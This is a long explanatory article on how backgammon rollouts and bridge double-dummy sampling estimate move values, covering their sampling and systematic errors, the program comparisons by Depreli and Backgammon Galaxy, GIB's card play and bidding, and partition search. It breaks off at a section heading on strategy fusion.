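With variance reduction, a rollout of a few thousand trials can have a 95% margin of less than a hundredth of a point, but that margin covers only the luck of the dice, and the answer can still be far off. Norm Wiggins based a book of backgammon problems on rollouts by Jellyfish, the strongest program available at the time. *Wiggins's Boards, Blots, and Double Shots*, a study on Timothy Chow's website, rechecks the positions with Extreme Gammon, a newer commercial program, using full rollouts where the two programs seemed to disagree. In one problem, the play Jellyfish had favoured came out 0.124 points behind another, with a margin of 0.007 on each result. In a second, the best play, by 0.039 points, was one the book doesn't mention.

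More trials with Jellyfish would probably not have corrected these answers, because they don't reduce the systematic error. This error is the difference between the position's value when Jellyfish plays both sides, Vπ(s), and its true value, V(s).

### Do both sides' mistakes cancel?

A rollout can still be accurate if the two sides' mistakes do equal harm on average. Kit Woolsey, writing in GammOnLine, thought that most individual mistakes did little harm anyway. In one position he gave as an example, Jellyfish, playing without lookahead, badly misplayed a double 1. The mistake affects a trial only if that position and that roll come up, which seldom happens because the trials spread out over so many positions after each side's first roll. Woolsey therefore recommended checking how the program plays the first few rolls.

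A mistake is more serious if the program repeats it throughout a type of game. In the 1990s Woolsey compared rollouts by Expert Backgammon, which used handwritten rules, to rollouts by a slightly weaker program of his own. In some simple positions, where one side holds a point in the opponent's territory and waits for a chance to hit, the programs' equity estimates differed by as much as 0.100 points. At least one program was misplaying one side badly, but Woolsey couldn't easily find the mistakes.

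Zare tested a position where mistakes had no chance to cancel. Black has to contain a single white checker, while White has almost no choices to make. Since White's play is practically fixed, the only question is how close the base player comes to Black's best policy. No policy can do better than the best one, so from Black's side

Vπ(s) ≤ V(s)

Apart from sampling error, every rollout therefore underestimates Black's equity, and a higher result is closer to the truth. These are some of Zare's results:

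| Base player | Trials | Black's cubeless equity | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jellyfish, one turn ahead | 9,000 | 0.464 | ±0.004 |
| Snowie 3, no lookahead | 21,600 | 0.505 | ±0.013 |
| Snowie 3, one turn ahead, few candidate plays | 1,440 | 0.496 | ±0.008 |
| Snowie 3, one turn ahead, many candidate plays | 1,440 | 0.509 | ±0.008 |
| Snowie 3, two turns ahead, many candidate plays | 720 | 0.540 | ±0.012 |

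The Jellyfish rollout has the narrowest margin and the largest error. Its result is at least 0.06 points too low even if the best Snowie result was somewhat lucky.

A rollout of such a position gives a lower limit for Black's equity. If it shows that White should refuse a double, that conclusion holds, because Black's true equity is at least as high. A rollout showing that White can barely accept is much weaker evidence, since a better Black player might win often enough to make refusing correct.

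A rollout that plays both sides equally badly can still be inaccurate when one side is harder to play than the other, although the magazine writer of 1980 was reassured by this equal weakness.

### Comparing two plays

If the rollouts of plays A and B have systematic errors e(A) and e(B), the estimated difference between the plays is off by e(A) − e(B). Equal errors cancel, as they did when TD-Gammon's network scored similar positions. But if a program undervalues Black by 0.07 points after A and 0.01 after B, the comparison is off by 0.06, which is enough to reverse many decisions.

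Woolsey found that rollouts usually compared two plays accurately when the plays led to fairly similar positions, because the program then made similar mistakes after both. The results for Wiggins's book fit this. In many of the problems, Extreme Gammon's equities differed substantially from Jellyfish's, but the same play was best by a similar margin. The study lists ten notable disagreements among more than a hundred problems, although it used a quick truncated rollout to decide which positions to examine more closely.

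Using a rollout to decide whether to accept a double is riskier. Refusing loses exactly one point at the current stake, so a player should accept if playing on at the doubled stake loses less than that on average. The rollout's estimate of the equity from playing on must itself be accurate, because the loss from refusing is known exactly and has no error to cancel the rollout's.

Comparisons can also fail when two plays lead to different kinds of game. With an opening 2-1, a player can "slot", leaving a lone checker on an important point and hoping to cover it next turn, or "split" the two checkers furthest back. If the opponent hits the slotted checker, the player has three checkers back and is more likely to end up in a back game, a defence that depends on hitting a late shot from deep in the opponent's home. In 2000 the programs still played the later stages of back games badly. Their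 rollouts slightly favoured the split, and Woolsey thought the programs' weakness in back games might be enough to explain the difference.

Snowie 4, released in 2002, played back games much better than older programs. *Snowie 4*, an early review, says that the new program favoured the slot in almost every situation, and that older programs would not have favoured it however many rollouts they ran. This doesn't prove that the slot is right, but it supports Woolsey's suspicion that the answer depended on how well the program played a kind of game that might arise many moves later.

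### What truncation adds

A truncated trial ends with an evaluation instead of a result, which adds a term to Zare's bookkeeping:

Final Evaluation = Initial Equity + Net Luck + Net Skill + Evaluation Bias

GNU Backgammon's manual gives two reasons why this evaluation bias may be small. The trials end in many different positions, so some of the errors cancel, and when the rollout compares two plays, both share much of the remaining error. According to the manual, truncated rollouts are therefore better for choosing between moves than for measuring equity.

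Zare's example is a roll of 3-1 that Black can use either to hit or to make a strong point. After 108 trials of each play, truncated at a depth of five, hitting scored 0.030 ± 0.006 and making the point scored 0.013 ± 0.008. The difference is 0.017 ± 0.010, where the margin is √(0.006² + 0.008²), so luck is unlikely to explain it. But the two plays lead to different kinds of position, and an evaluation function that slightly overrates one kind could produce the same gap. Zare would trust truncated rollouts for choosing between two similar ways of splitting the back checkers, but not for deciding whether to hit or whether to double.

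### Checking rollouts against exact answers

Once both sides are bearing off and can no longer hit each other, a program can calculate the true equity by working backwards from finished games, averaging over the 21 rolls and taking the best play for each. The table that Strehl used covers positions where each side has at most eight checkers left, and includes the doubling cube. Eight or fewer checkers can stand on the six home points in 3,003 ways, so the table needs about nine million pairs of arrangements. Allowing all 15 checkers raises this to about 2.9 billion. A rollout that reaches a position in such a table can stop there without adding any error.

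These tables showed that programs could misplay even simple bear-offs. Kent Goulding found that Jellyfish misplayed several such positions in its rollouts by failing to take off a checker when it should have. Later versions used an accurate database instead.

Zare describes a bear-off position where Black owns the cube and wins 71.8% of the time. The exact equities are 0.815 if Black redoubles and 0.775 if Black waits, so Black should redouble. Snowie 3 had the correct winning chances, but its rollout with the cube in play favored waiting. After 2,592 trials, it gave 0.812 ± 0.002 for redoubling and 0.827 ± 0.003 for waiting. The value for waiting was 0.052 too high, about 17 times its margin of error.

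The cause was one bad decision by White. If Black waits and both sides take off two more checkers, Black doubles next turn and Snowie, playing White, accepts when it should refuse. It accepts because its formula assumes that White may get to redouble later, even though the game is almost over. Waiting is therefore better against Snowie, and the rollout correctly measured the value of a game between two copies of Snowie. Zare calculated that redoubling at once becomes right if the opponent would refuse the later double even a third of the time.

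### Depreli's studies

No exact table covers the middle of the game, so testers usually grade programs against long rollouts. *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?* describes two studies by Michael Depreli, from 2005 and 2010, and a 2012 update. In each study, two programs played 500 games against each other. Several programs then analysed every decision, and rollouts settled their disagreements. A program's total error is the equity its choices would have lost according to those rollouts.

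In 2005, Snowie rolled out 626 positions. GNU Backgammon 0.14 had the lowest total error, at 11.0 points, followed by Snowie 4 at 12.5. Jellyfish's total was 28.7. The 2010 study included smaller disagreements and more programs, which raised the number of decisions to 4,903. Volunteers rolled these out using GNU Backgammon, set to look two turns ahead, with up to 1,296 trials.

The 2010 study also tested two truncated rollouts that Extreme Gammon could use to choose a move. XGR ran 3,600 trials of six turns each, mostly without lookahead. XGR+ ran only 360 trials of seven turns each, but it more than made up for this by using variance reduction and looking one turn ahead for the first two plays. Its total error was 16.4, compared with 27.2 for XGR and 22.8 for Extreme Gammon's deepest plain search, which looked four turns ahead ("5-ply").

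Before pruning, a search four turns ahead has to cover 21⁴, or 194,481, sequences of distinct rolls. XGR+ sampled a few hundred longer sequences. Searching deeper didn't always reduce error. GNU Backgammon's total error rose from 42.4 when it looked two turns ahead to 47.1 when it looked three. Its checker play improved, but it lost much more equity by doubling when it shouldn't and by refusing doubles it should have accepted.

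The 2012 update used stronger reference rollouts by Extreme Gammon 2, with at least 1,296 trials, continued until the error was below 0.005. It also graded the GNU Backgammon rollouts that had been the reference in 2010:

| Method | Total error |
|---|---|
| Extreme Gammon 2, XGR++ (truncated rollout) | 4.232 |
| GNU Backgammon's reference rollouts from 2010 | 6.339 |
| Extreme Gammon 2, XGR+ (truncated rollout) | 6.608 |
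| Extreme Gammon 2, four turns ahead ("5-ply") | 9.163 |
| Extreme Gammon 2, three turns ahead ("4-ply") | 12.028 |
| Extreme Gammon 2, XGR (truncated rollout) | 14.887 |

XGR++ had less than half the error of the deepest plain search, and less error than the full GNU Backgammon rollouts that had served as the reference two years earlier. But XGR++ and the new reference rollouts came from the same program, a problem Tesauro and Galperin had warned about in 1996, when they used TD-Gammon's own rollouts to grade its truncated ones. If the GNU rollouts had remained the reference, their total error would have been zero by definition. The article presumes that most of the 6.339 points of error are mistakes by GNU Backgammon, but some must be mistakes in the new rollouts.

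The choice of reference also changed the older program's scores. XGR+ in Extreme Gammon's first version had a total error of 16.4 in 2010 and 13.3 in 2012. The studies only rolled out positions where the programs disagreed, so no reference could reveal a mistake that all the programs shared.

### Two references, 17 millipoints apart

Backgammon Galaxy, an online playing site, later compared programs against two references instead of one. It has a commercial interest in the results, because its paid memberships include analysis by its own modified version of GNU Backgammon.

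The site used 1,721 positions in which a user had blundered, covering many types of game. Each program estimated the equity twice, once without a double and once after an accepted double, which gave 3,442 predictions. The test measured how close these came to the reference equities, not whether the program chose the right play, so errors common to two plays could not cancel.

Extreme Gammon and GNU Backgammon each produced a set of reference rollouts. Both used 1,296 trials per rollout, variance reduction, quasi-random dice and truncation at the bear-off. Extreme Gammon looked further ahead when moving the checkers and used short rollouts for its doubling decisions. The table gives the average absolute difference in millipoints.

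| Method | From Extreme Gammon's reference | From GNU Backgammon's reference |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Backgammon, four turns ahead ("4-ply") | 43.0 | 36.8 |
| Extreme Gammon, three turns ahead ("4-ply") | 37.5 | 34.8 |
| Galaxy's standard truncated or full rollout ("Gnu Rollout") | 33.6 | 26.5 |
| Galaxy's longer version ("Gnu Deep Rollout") | 27.8 | 20.2 |
| Extreme Gammon's XGR++ | 21.6 | 21.4 |
| The other program's reference rollout | 17.0 | 17.0 |

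XGR++ came closer than the four-ply search to both sets of reference rollouts. It was the closest method to Extreme Gammon's rollouts, but Galaxy's deep rollout was the closest to GNU Backgammon's. In both cases, the closest method belonged to the same family as the program that produced the reference.

The average difference of 17.0 millipoints between the two references also limits how accurate they can be. Their average errors must add up to at least 17.0, so at least one reference is off by 8.5 or more on average. The difference doesn't set an upper limit on the errors, because both programs could be wrong in the same direction.

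XGR++ is probably more accurate than the four-ply search. For the two to be equally accurate, Extreme Gammon's reference would have to be off by at least 8 millipoints on average, with nearly all of its errors favouring XGR++. The GNU reference also shows a similar gap. XGR++ and Galaxy's deep rollout differ by only 1.2 millipoints on the GNU reference, which is much too little to rank them.

### How much of the difference is chance?

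Some of the 17.0 millipoints must be sampling error, since each reference used only 1,296 trials. If two independent rollouts have the same standard error SE and their errors follow a normal distribution, their average absolute difference due to chance is

2 × SE / √π ≈ 1.13 × SE

If chance accounted for all 17.0 millipoints, each rollout would have a standard error of about 15 millipoints, which implies a standard deviation of 0.015 × √1,296 = 0.54 points per adjusted trial.

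Published rollouts suggest a smaller figure. In the study of Wiggins's book, most of the 95% margins were between 0.004 and 0.009 after 5,184 trials. With a quarter as many trials, they would double to between 0.008 and 0.018, for a standard error of about 4 to 9 millipoints. Chance alone would then produce an average difference of 4.5 to 10. Independent errors add as squares, so removing the larger of these would leave

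√(17.0² − 10²) ≈ 14 millipoints

On these assumptions, most of the disagreement is systematic. The estimate of sampling error could be too low for Galaxy's positions if luck plays a larger part in them, or if GNU Backgammon's adjustment removes less of it. Repeating some rollouts with the same program and new dice would check this directly, because any difference would then be sampling error.

The "correct" play in these tests is therefore the one that a particular program's rollout ranks first under particular settings. This is accurate enough to identify a blunder of a tenth of a point. If two plays are a hundredth of a point apart, another reference rollout could well reverse their order, unless the plays are similar enough for the errors to cancel. Backgammon Galaxy itself says that for the strongest programs, deciding which rollout to trust "remains challenging".

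### The programs of 2025 and 2026

Truncated rollouts have nevertheless become the usual way to grade both people and programs. Strehl describes the most common measure, Extreme Gammon's Performance Rating (PR):

PR = 500 × equity lost / number of unforced decisions

XGR++ calculates how much equity each decision loses. A performance rating (PR) of 1 means an average loss of 2 millipoints per decision. The Backgammon Masters Awarding Body awards its Grand Master title for a PR of 4 or lower, and players generally regard a PR below about 2 as superhuman.

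The developer of BGBlitz, a commercial program, previously used Depreli's positions. The program's release history (BGBlitz, 2025) gives a total error of 43.4 for its 2014 network at "3-ply", down from 66. In February 2026, BGBlitz (2026) announced a new network, TachiAI VI, in a test version. In 20 matches to five points, its average PR was 0.42 when looking two turns ahead, 0.33 at three and 0.29 at four. The medians were lower, from 0.34 to 0.17, so a few matches with large mistakes raised the averages. These are the developer's own figures, and 20 matches are too few to measure such small differences precisely.

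Whittington (2026), in *New Release*, introduced Backgammon-NN, whose strongest setting chooses moves by rollout in about 0.8 seconds. Mark Young tested it in 1,000 matches to 11 points against GNU Backgammon looking four turns ahead. Backgammon-NN won 514 of them. The 95% range for its winning rate was 48.3% to 54.5%, so the test doesn't show which program is stronger. Unlike a PR, though, a match result doesn't depend on rollouts to judge the moves.

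Strehl lists several other new programs. HedgeHog's developer reports that its Fox network won 31.5 millipoints per game over ten million games against GNU Backgammon's network, with neither side looking ahead. Raccoon's developer reports that it won about 47 millipoints per game over 18,000 games without the cube. Ordinary results over that many games have a 95% margin of error of about 20 millipoints. GNU Backgammon evaluates roughly 3,500 times as many positions per second as Raccoon. Strehl also measured PRs of 0.29 for PureTD, 0.40 for Open Sage and 0.51 for GNU Backgammon over 1,000 games that each program played against itself, looking two turns ahead.

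Strehl's results also test PR itself, and they show that, on average, XGR++ measures the difference between PureTD and GNU Backgammon very well. Without lookahead, PureTD had a PR of 0.80 and GNU 2.21, which means that GNU lost 2.82 millipoints more per decision. Over their ten million games, GNU lost by 85.2 millipoints per game. The two figures match if each player makes about 30 decisions per game. With one turn of lookahead, GNU's PR was 1.25, so on the same assumption it should have lost by 27 millipoints per game, and it lost by 27.2. With two turns, its PR was 0.51, so it should have won by about 17, and it won by 20.7 ± 4.

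Even with chance averaged out, a rollout can still be badly wrong about a single position, or at least very far from another strong program's result. Strehl shows a position in which Black has to re-enter a checker with a 5-2 and can also hit. Extreme Gammon's rollouts rate the hit at least 0.2 points worse than a quieter play. A GNU Backgammon rollout also favours a quieter play, but only slightly. PureTD's rollouts, which look three turns ahead, rate the hit about 0.1 points better.

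Agreement among most of the programs wouldn't necessarily settle such a case. Open Sage, Raccoon and Backgammon-NN all learned from values GNU Backgammon calculated, so they may share its mistakes. PureTD learned only from games against itself.

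## How do bridge programs use trials when cards are hidden?

A bridge program samples only the hidden cards, then solves each deal double dummy, using an exact search that treats all four hands as visible. A backgammon rollout samples the dice instead, and a fallible base player chooses the moves.

### From a million-pound offer to GIB

David Levy proposed sampling the hidden cards in 1989, when bridge programs were very weak. The title of his article, "The Million Pound Bridge Program", presumably refers to an offer by Zia Mahmood, one of the world's leading players. Tech Monitor reported that Mahmood had offered £1 million of his own money for the first program to beat him and his partner.

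For years nobody built a strong program that way. Programmers instead tried to imitate people, by having the program classify each deal and apply a standard technique. In 1994 the world champion Bob Hamman said these programs "would have to improve to be hopeless."

Bridge players measure such differences in International Match Points (IMPs), a scale that compares two tables' results on the same deal and reduces the effect of large swings. According to Ginsberg, an expert beats an average club player by about 1.5 IMPs per deal. New planning techniques improved the program Bridge Baron by about a third of an IMP, less than a quarter of that gap.

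Ginsberg's program GIB, introduced in 1998, was the first strong program to use Levy's idea.

### Choosing a card

To choose among the legal cards, GIB originally worked as follows:

1. It dealt the unseen cards many times, keeping only deals that fitted the auction and the play so far.
2. For each deal d and each candidate card m, it played m and solved the rest of the deal double dummy. This gave a score s(m, d).
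3. It added up each card's scores over all the deals and played the card with the highest total.

The solver has to find the actual score for every card, because knowing which card is best in each deal isn't enough to compare totals. The choice also depends on what the program counts. Suppose the declarer needs nine tricks without trumps. Under the usual scoring, with the lower set of bonuses and penalties, nine tricks score 400, ten score 430 and eight lose 50. These are the results of two cards over 50 deals:

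| Card | Results in 50 deals | Average tricks | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine tricks in 30, eight in 20 | 8.6 | 11,000 |
| B | Ten tricks in 25, eight in 25 | 9.0 | 9,500 |

Card B takes more tricks on average, but card A fulfils the contract more often and has the higher score.

Both cards face the same 50 deals, so much of the luck cancels, as it does when backgammon programs match the dice. Suppose A succeeds where B fails in 10% of deals, B succeeds where A fails in 2%, and both succeed in another 50%. Their success rates are 60% and 52%. With 50 separate deals for each card, the standard error of the difference would be 9.9 percentage points. With 50 shared deals it is

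√[(0.10 + 0.02 − 0.08²) / 50] = 0.048

or 4.8 points. Sharing the deals therefore does the work of more than four times as many separate ones.

### How many deals are enough?

GIB normally sampled 50 deals, far fewer than the 135,000 trials needed to separate two close backgammon plays. In *Recursive Monte Carlo Search for Bridge Card Play*, Bouzy, Rimbaud and Ventos measured the effect of larger samples by matching pairs of players that differed only in the number of deals they sampled. Each match used 100 no-trump deals without an auction, and the players played each deal twice, switching sides.

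| Deals sampled per decision | Gain from the larger sample, in tricks per deal |
|---|---|
| 3 against 1 | +1.3 |
| 10 against 3 | +0.8 |
| 30 against 10 | +0.25 |
| 100 against 30 | −0.05 |
| 300 against 100 | +0.10 |
| 1,000 against 300 | −0.15 |

The standard error is about 0.12 tricks, so the last three results could all be due to chance. Bouzy and colleagues put the plateau at 100 deals. Beyond that, sampling error seldom changes the choice of card enough to matter, and the main remaining error is systematic, caused by solving each deal as if everyone could see all the hands.

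A version that replaced the exact solver with random play, as in Abramson's Othello sampler, stopped improving at about 3,000 deals. It still lost by 2.7 tricks per deal to the version that solved 100 deals exactly. Exact solving worked much better than random play, even though it makes a false assumption about what the players can see.

### Fitting the deals to the auction

A large sample is of little use if its deals don't fit the auction. Players bid to describe their cards to their partners, so the auction reveals much about the hidden hands.

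GIB first turned the auction into constraints on each hand. If an opponent's bids showed at least five spades and a strong hand, for example, GIB dealt that player five or more spades and rejected the deals where the hand was too weak. It dealt without bias within the limits on suit lengths. It then passed each remaining deal to its own bidding module and kept the deal only if the module would have made the same bids as the players. The whole process took one or two seconds.

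This works only if GIB interprets the bids correctly. If the opponents use a bid to mean something else, the program samples from the wrong set of deals, and sampling more deals does not correct the error.

### What a defender's card reveals

The play also gives clues, but GIB couldn't check them in the same way. To test whether a defender would have played a given card from a given hand, GIB would have had to run its whole card-selection procedure from that defender's seat, for every past play in every sampled deal. It instead used Bayes' rule, which adjusts the probability of a hypothesis according to how well it predicts what happened.

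In Ginsberg's example, GIB leads the 5 of a suit and West, the next player, doesn't play the king. GIB's analysis indicates that in 80% of the deals where West holds the king, failing to play it would be a mistake. Assume that West never makes this mistake, and that West was as likely as not to hold the king beforehand. The two ways for West to play a low card then have these probabilities:

- West has the king but is right to keep it: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1
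- West doesn't have the king: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The probability that West has the king falls from one-half to 0.1/0.6, or one-sixth. (Ginsberg gives odds of 4 to 1 against the king, which is the ratio of 80% to 20%. But a defender without the king fails to play it every time, so the ratio should be 100% to 20%, or 5 to 1.)

GIB applied such probabilities by giving each deal a weight w(d) and choosing the card with the highest value of

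Σ w(d) s(m, d)

If West has the king in 25 of 50 sampled deals, each of those deals gets a weight of 0.2 and each of the others a weight of 1. The deals with the king then make up 5/30 of the total weight, which is the required one-sixth. This weighting reduces the effective sample size, because the 25 lightly weighted deals contribute little. By a standard formula, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, this sample is equivalent to about 35 equally weighted deals.

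The inference also depends on how well West defends. GIB identifies mistakes double dummy, but West can't see the declarer's cards. If West wrongly keeps the king in a quarter of the deals where playing it is right, the probability that West keeps it rises from 20% to 40%. The probability that West still has it is then 0.2/0.7, or 29%, instead of 17%. GIB also adjusts for the signals that defenders send each other through their choice of low cards.

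### Solving a deal in a second

Sampling many deals would be impractical if each took an hour to solve. A player has about four legal cards on average, so the full game tree for one deal contains roughly 4⁵², or 2 × 10³¹, lines of play.

Two standard techniques remove most of this work. Alpha-beta pruning stops examining a move as soon as one reply shows it can't be better than a move already found. A transposition table stores the value of each position, so the program doesn't solve it again when a different order of moves leads to it. According to *Monte Carlo Methods* (Dr. Dobb's, 2000), an article by Ginsberg for programmers, these techniques reduce the effective number of branches per turn from 4 to about 1.7. That still leaves around 10¹² positions. GIB's solver examined about 15,000 positions per second on 1990s desktop computers, so a single deal would have taken about two years.

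Partition search, which stores sets of positions instead of single ones, closed most of the remaining gap. *Partition Search* (Ginsberg, 1996) reported that the technique helped in bridge about as much as alpha-beta pruning helps an ordinary minimax search.

The noughts-and-crosses position described earlier, where an ordinary search has to refute O's four moves separately, shows how it works. Once X has completed the top row, the other six squares don't matter, so the program can store the top row with six question marks below it. This pattern covers about 3⁶, or 729, positions. The program can then work backwards and store the set of positions where X is to move and needs only one more square in that row. Several of O's moves lead to positions in this set, so the program looks up their value instead of searching again.

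In bridge, the question marks are low cards. Stone, Sturtevant and Schaeffer, in *Scaling and Validating Set-Based Retrograde Analysis*, give an ending in which each player has two spades:

| North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 | 3, 2 | 7, 6 | 5, 4 |

North leads and wins both tricks with the 9 and the 8, whoever holds the other six cards. Those cards can lie in 90 different ways, and the program stores all 90 as a single entry, with an x for each low card. Bridge writers use the same notation, but the program writes an x only after its search has proved that the card's rank never wins a trick.

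The stored sets are larger if each search answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the declarer can take at least nine tricks. To store an exact number of tricks, the program has to check that the best play is still available throughout the set and that no better one has appeared. A yes-or-no answer needs only one of these checks. There are 14 possible results, from 0 to 13 tricks, so four yes-or-no questions are always enough to find the exact number.

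Ginsberg tested partition search on 1,000 random deals with 12 to 48 cards left. If the conventional search examined x positions, partition search examined about

1.57 × x^0.76

A search of a million positions therefore shrank to about 57,000. The number of positions grows as b^D, where b is the effective number of branches and D is the number of turns, so this amounts to replacing b with about b^0.76. Alpha-beta pruning replaces b with b^0.75 if the program tries moves in random order, and with b^0.5 if it always tries the best move first.

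GIB's solver examined an average of 18,000 positions per 52-card deal, which took about a second. That corresponds to 1.2 branches per turn. Partition search alone would reduce 1.7 branches only to about 1.5 (1.7^0.76), if the formula still held for full deals. Ginsberg's magazine article attributes the 1.2 figure to partition search and better move ordering combined.

GIB saved further time by dropping a card once its total could no longer catch up with another's. Partition search also helped GIB compare the candidate cards, because different cards often led to positions in the same stored set.

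### The solvers of today

Bo Haglund released DDS, the most widely used free solver, in 2006. Søren Hein became co-author in 2014, according to its website, *Double Dummy Solver*. *The αµ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) describes DDS as an alpha-beta search with partition search and many other optimisations. According to dds-bridge's *Introduction to DDS3*, the 2026 version has modernised code but the same search algorithm. It solves batches of deals in parallel by default.

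Published timings are mostly informal. *The State of Automated Bridge Play* (Bethe, 2010) gives an average of six seconds per deal for Deep Finesse, then the best-known solver among bridge players. In a 2023 forum thread, *Dealer software with Double Dummy Solver*, a user reports finding the "par" result of 1,000 deals in just under two minutes on a laptop, or about 0.12 seconds per deal. Par is the score if both sides bid perfectly with all the cards in view. Calculating it normally takes 20 double-dummy results, one for each combination of four declarers and five choices of trumps (including none), which works out to about 6 milliseconds per result. At this rate, a program could solve 50 deals for one contract in about 0.3 seconds.

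Some deals take much longer to solve than the average. *Double Dummy Solver*, from the documentation for the dealing program Deal, describes one that took an early version of DDS more than 90 minutes. Each player had no cards in one suit. A player who can't follow suit may play any card, so there are many more legal plays to search.

Stone and colleagues now describe a single deal as easy to solve and are trying to solve every possible deal. They work backwards from the last trick, storing sets of deals in a database. *Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* (2025) covers every ending with 28 cards left. Their later work extends this to 32 cards, grouping 3 × 10¹⁹ distinct positions into 2 × 10¹³ sets. That computation took more than 200 years of processor time on up to 20,000 cores. They want to use the databases to improve bidding, where a program may need results for an enormous number of deals.

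### How well did GIB play?

Ginsberg tested GIB on Bridge Master, a commercial set of 180 problems for the declarer. If the player makes a mistake, Bridge Master moves the defenders' cards, where necessary, so that the contract fails and a lucky guess can't succeed. GIB had 90 seconds for each deal and sampled at most 50 layouts per decision. Bridge Baron 6 had up to ten seconds for each card, though it usually took much less.

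GIB solved 100 of the 180 problems (55.6%) and Bridge Baron solved 33 (18.3%). The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the conditions weren't quite equal. GIB received the auction, which mattered on a few deals, while Bridge Baron could not take it as input. This version of Bridge Baron also lacked the newer planning techniques.

GIB solved another 16 problems, for a total of 64.4%, when it was given up to 100 seconds per card, samples of 100 deals, and explanations of the opponents' bids and opening leads that Ginsberg had prepared by hand. The three changes seemed to contribute about equally, so better information about the hidden hands helped about as much as doubling the sample.

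Because of such results, the organisers of the 1998 world championships in France invited GIB to a contest in declarer play. It faced 34 of the world's best card players on 12 very difficult problems over two days. GIB sampled 500 deals per decision and took about ten minutes per problem, while the humans had up to 90. In earlier tests, more time had brought little or no improvement. GIB led at the halfway point and finished twelfth. *Last chance* (Robson, 1998) confirms GIB's place and reports Ginsberg's claim that this was the human race's last chance to beat a computer. Robson himself finished eighth.

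Twelve problems are too few to rank GIB precisely among experts, and the contest left out both bidding and defence. Ginsberg therefore also compared records of top-level human play with a large sample of GIB's games against itself, measuring how often a declarer turned a contract that could still succeed double dummy into one that couldn't. GIB and the humans made such mistakes at similar rates throughout the deal, and a comparison of defenders gave similar results. Ginsberg notes that this measure slightly favours GIB, because human declarers often choose plays that are hard to defend against without seeing all the cards, a skill that a double-dummy comparison doesn't measure.

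### Simulating the auction

Bidding is harder to simulate, because the meaning of a bid depends on an agreement between partners. Bridge programs store these agreements in large databases, and GIB's had about 3,000 rules. Earlier programs simply looked for the bid whose description best matched their cards. Human experts do something similar but settle close decisions by imagining how the auction and play would go, and GIB's method follows their example:

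1. Deal the unseen cards many times, consistent with the bidding so far.
2. For each candidate bid and each deal, use the database to predict the rest of the auction. If the database has no suggestion for a player, assume that the player passes.
3. Solve the final contract double dummy, and choose the bid with the highest total score.

Bridge players call this a Borel simulation, after the first player to describe it. The database supplies everyone's bids after the first choice, so it acts as a base player, which GIB's simulation of the play doesn't have. The database's errors therefore become systematic errors in the result.

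If the database's bids are too cautious, GIB predicts that its partner will bid too little, and bids more itself to compensate. When the partner is another copy of GIB, both do this, and together they bid too high.

A gap in the database can do more damage. Ginsberg's example is a missing or foolish response to a bid of seven diamonds, the contract to win all 13 tricks with diamonds as trumps. Suppose the opponents are about to make a contract worth 620 points, and GIB would fall six tricks short in seven diamonds. Real opponents would double, and GIB would lose 1,400. If the database has no rule for doubling here, the simulated opponents pass, and GIB loses only 300. Bidding seven diamonds then appears to save 320 points, although it would actually lose an extra 780, and simulating more deals would only reinforce the error.

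A program that looks up its bids directly would rarely encounter this gap, because few hands call for seven diamonds. GIB compares the predicted result of every candidate bid, so it tends to find the bids to which the database responds badly. Gundawar and colleagues found the same danger in chess, where a disastrous move could look excellent if the predicted reply was weak.

Ginsberg used three partial remedies. He used GIB's wild bids to find errors in the database and corrected them one by one, which was slow. He also made GIB less likely to choose a bid when the simulation predicted a result for the opponents far below what they could achieve by seeing each other's cards. But a good obstructive bid produces the same pattern, so this check could reject bids that really worked. Finally, he kept GIB's bids close to those the database suggested.

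In two contests of 20 deals each, scored against the average result of experts, GIB got +2 IMPs in 1998 and +9 in 2000. The runner-up, Blue Chip Bridge, got −35 and −2. The standard deviation is about 5.5 IMPs for a single deal, and so about 25 for a total over 20 deals. The contests therefore can't show that GIB bid as well as experts, and Ginsberg didn't think it did. Most of the deals happened to involve situations that GIB's database covered, and its bidding was much worse in other situations.

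### Skat and other card games

By 2001, according to Ginsberg, every competitive bridge program had switched to a similar method for card play, though GIB had by then adopted stronger techniques as declarer to correct some of the errors of double-dummy sampling. Cazenave and Ventos still described the method as the state of the art in 2019, and said that Wbridge5, then the computer world champion, used it. *Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* reports that the best programs still rely on partition search for both bidding and play, and that bidding has made almost no progress in the past 25 years.

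The method also spread to Skat, a German game for three players with a 32-card pack, in which the winner of the auction plays alone against the other two. *Search, Inference and Opponent Modelling in an Expert-Caliber Skat Player* (Long, 2011) describes a 2007 program by Kupferschmid and Helmert that sampled deals and solved them exactly. Skat needs a different kind of solver from bridge because players count the points on the cards they win instead of the number of tricks. Two neighbouring cards may be equally good at winning tricks but worth different numbers of points. The solver treats the positions that result from playing them as nearly equivalent, since their values can differ by no more than the difference in points between the two cards. The program won 17 of 18 games against XSkat, an earlier program.

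Long's own program, Kermit, also samples deals to choose its cards, and it plays at about the level of human experts, but it bids using evaluations learned from data. Long argues that searching sampled deals can choose good cards without accurately predicting who will win, but a bidder needs that prediction. Similarly, truncated rollouts in backgammon are better at comparing moves than at measuring equity.

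*The αµ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* lists Spades and Hearts as other trick-taking games where the method works. Ginsberg expected it to carry over to Hearts but had doubts about poker, where players depend much more on finding out what their opponents hold.

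## What does double-dummy sampling get wrong, and what repairs it?

A double-dummy result takes for granted that the declarer knows where every missing card is. Ginsberg gives an example that shows what this can cost. The declarer is missing the queen of spades, which either defender is equally likely to hold, and can play in four ways:

- Line A makes the contract if West has the queen.
- Line B makes it if East has the queen.
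- Line C puts off the choice between these two until later.
- Line D makes it wherever the queen is.

Suppose the program samples 50 deals and West has the queen in 25 of them.

| Line | Solver's wins, queen with West | Solver's wins, queen with East | Solver's total | Contracts a real declarer makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
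| D | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |

After line C, the solver makes the right choice in every deal because it can see the queen. A real declarer has to guess and is wrong half the time. GIB scores C and D equally, so it picks one at random and fails in a quarter of these deals, although D never fails. With 500 deals, both lines score 500 and still tie. If D won only 49 deals out of 50, GIB would consistently choose C.

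In symbols, let a be the later choice, d a deal and s(a, d) the result. The solver's average for line C is

(1/N) Σ max s(a, d), choosing the best a for each deal separately

but the declarer can get only

max (1/N) Σ s(a, d), choosing one a for all the deals

The first number can never be smaller than the second. For line C they are 1 and ½.

### Strategy fusion

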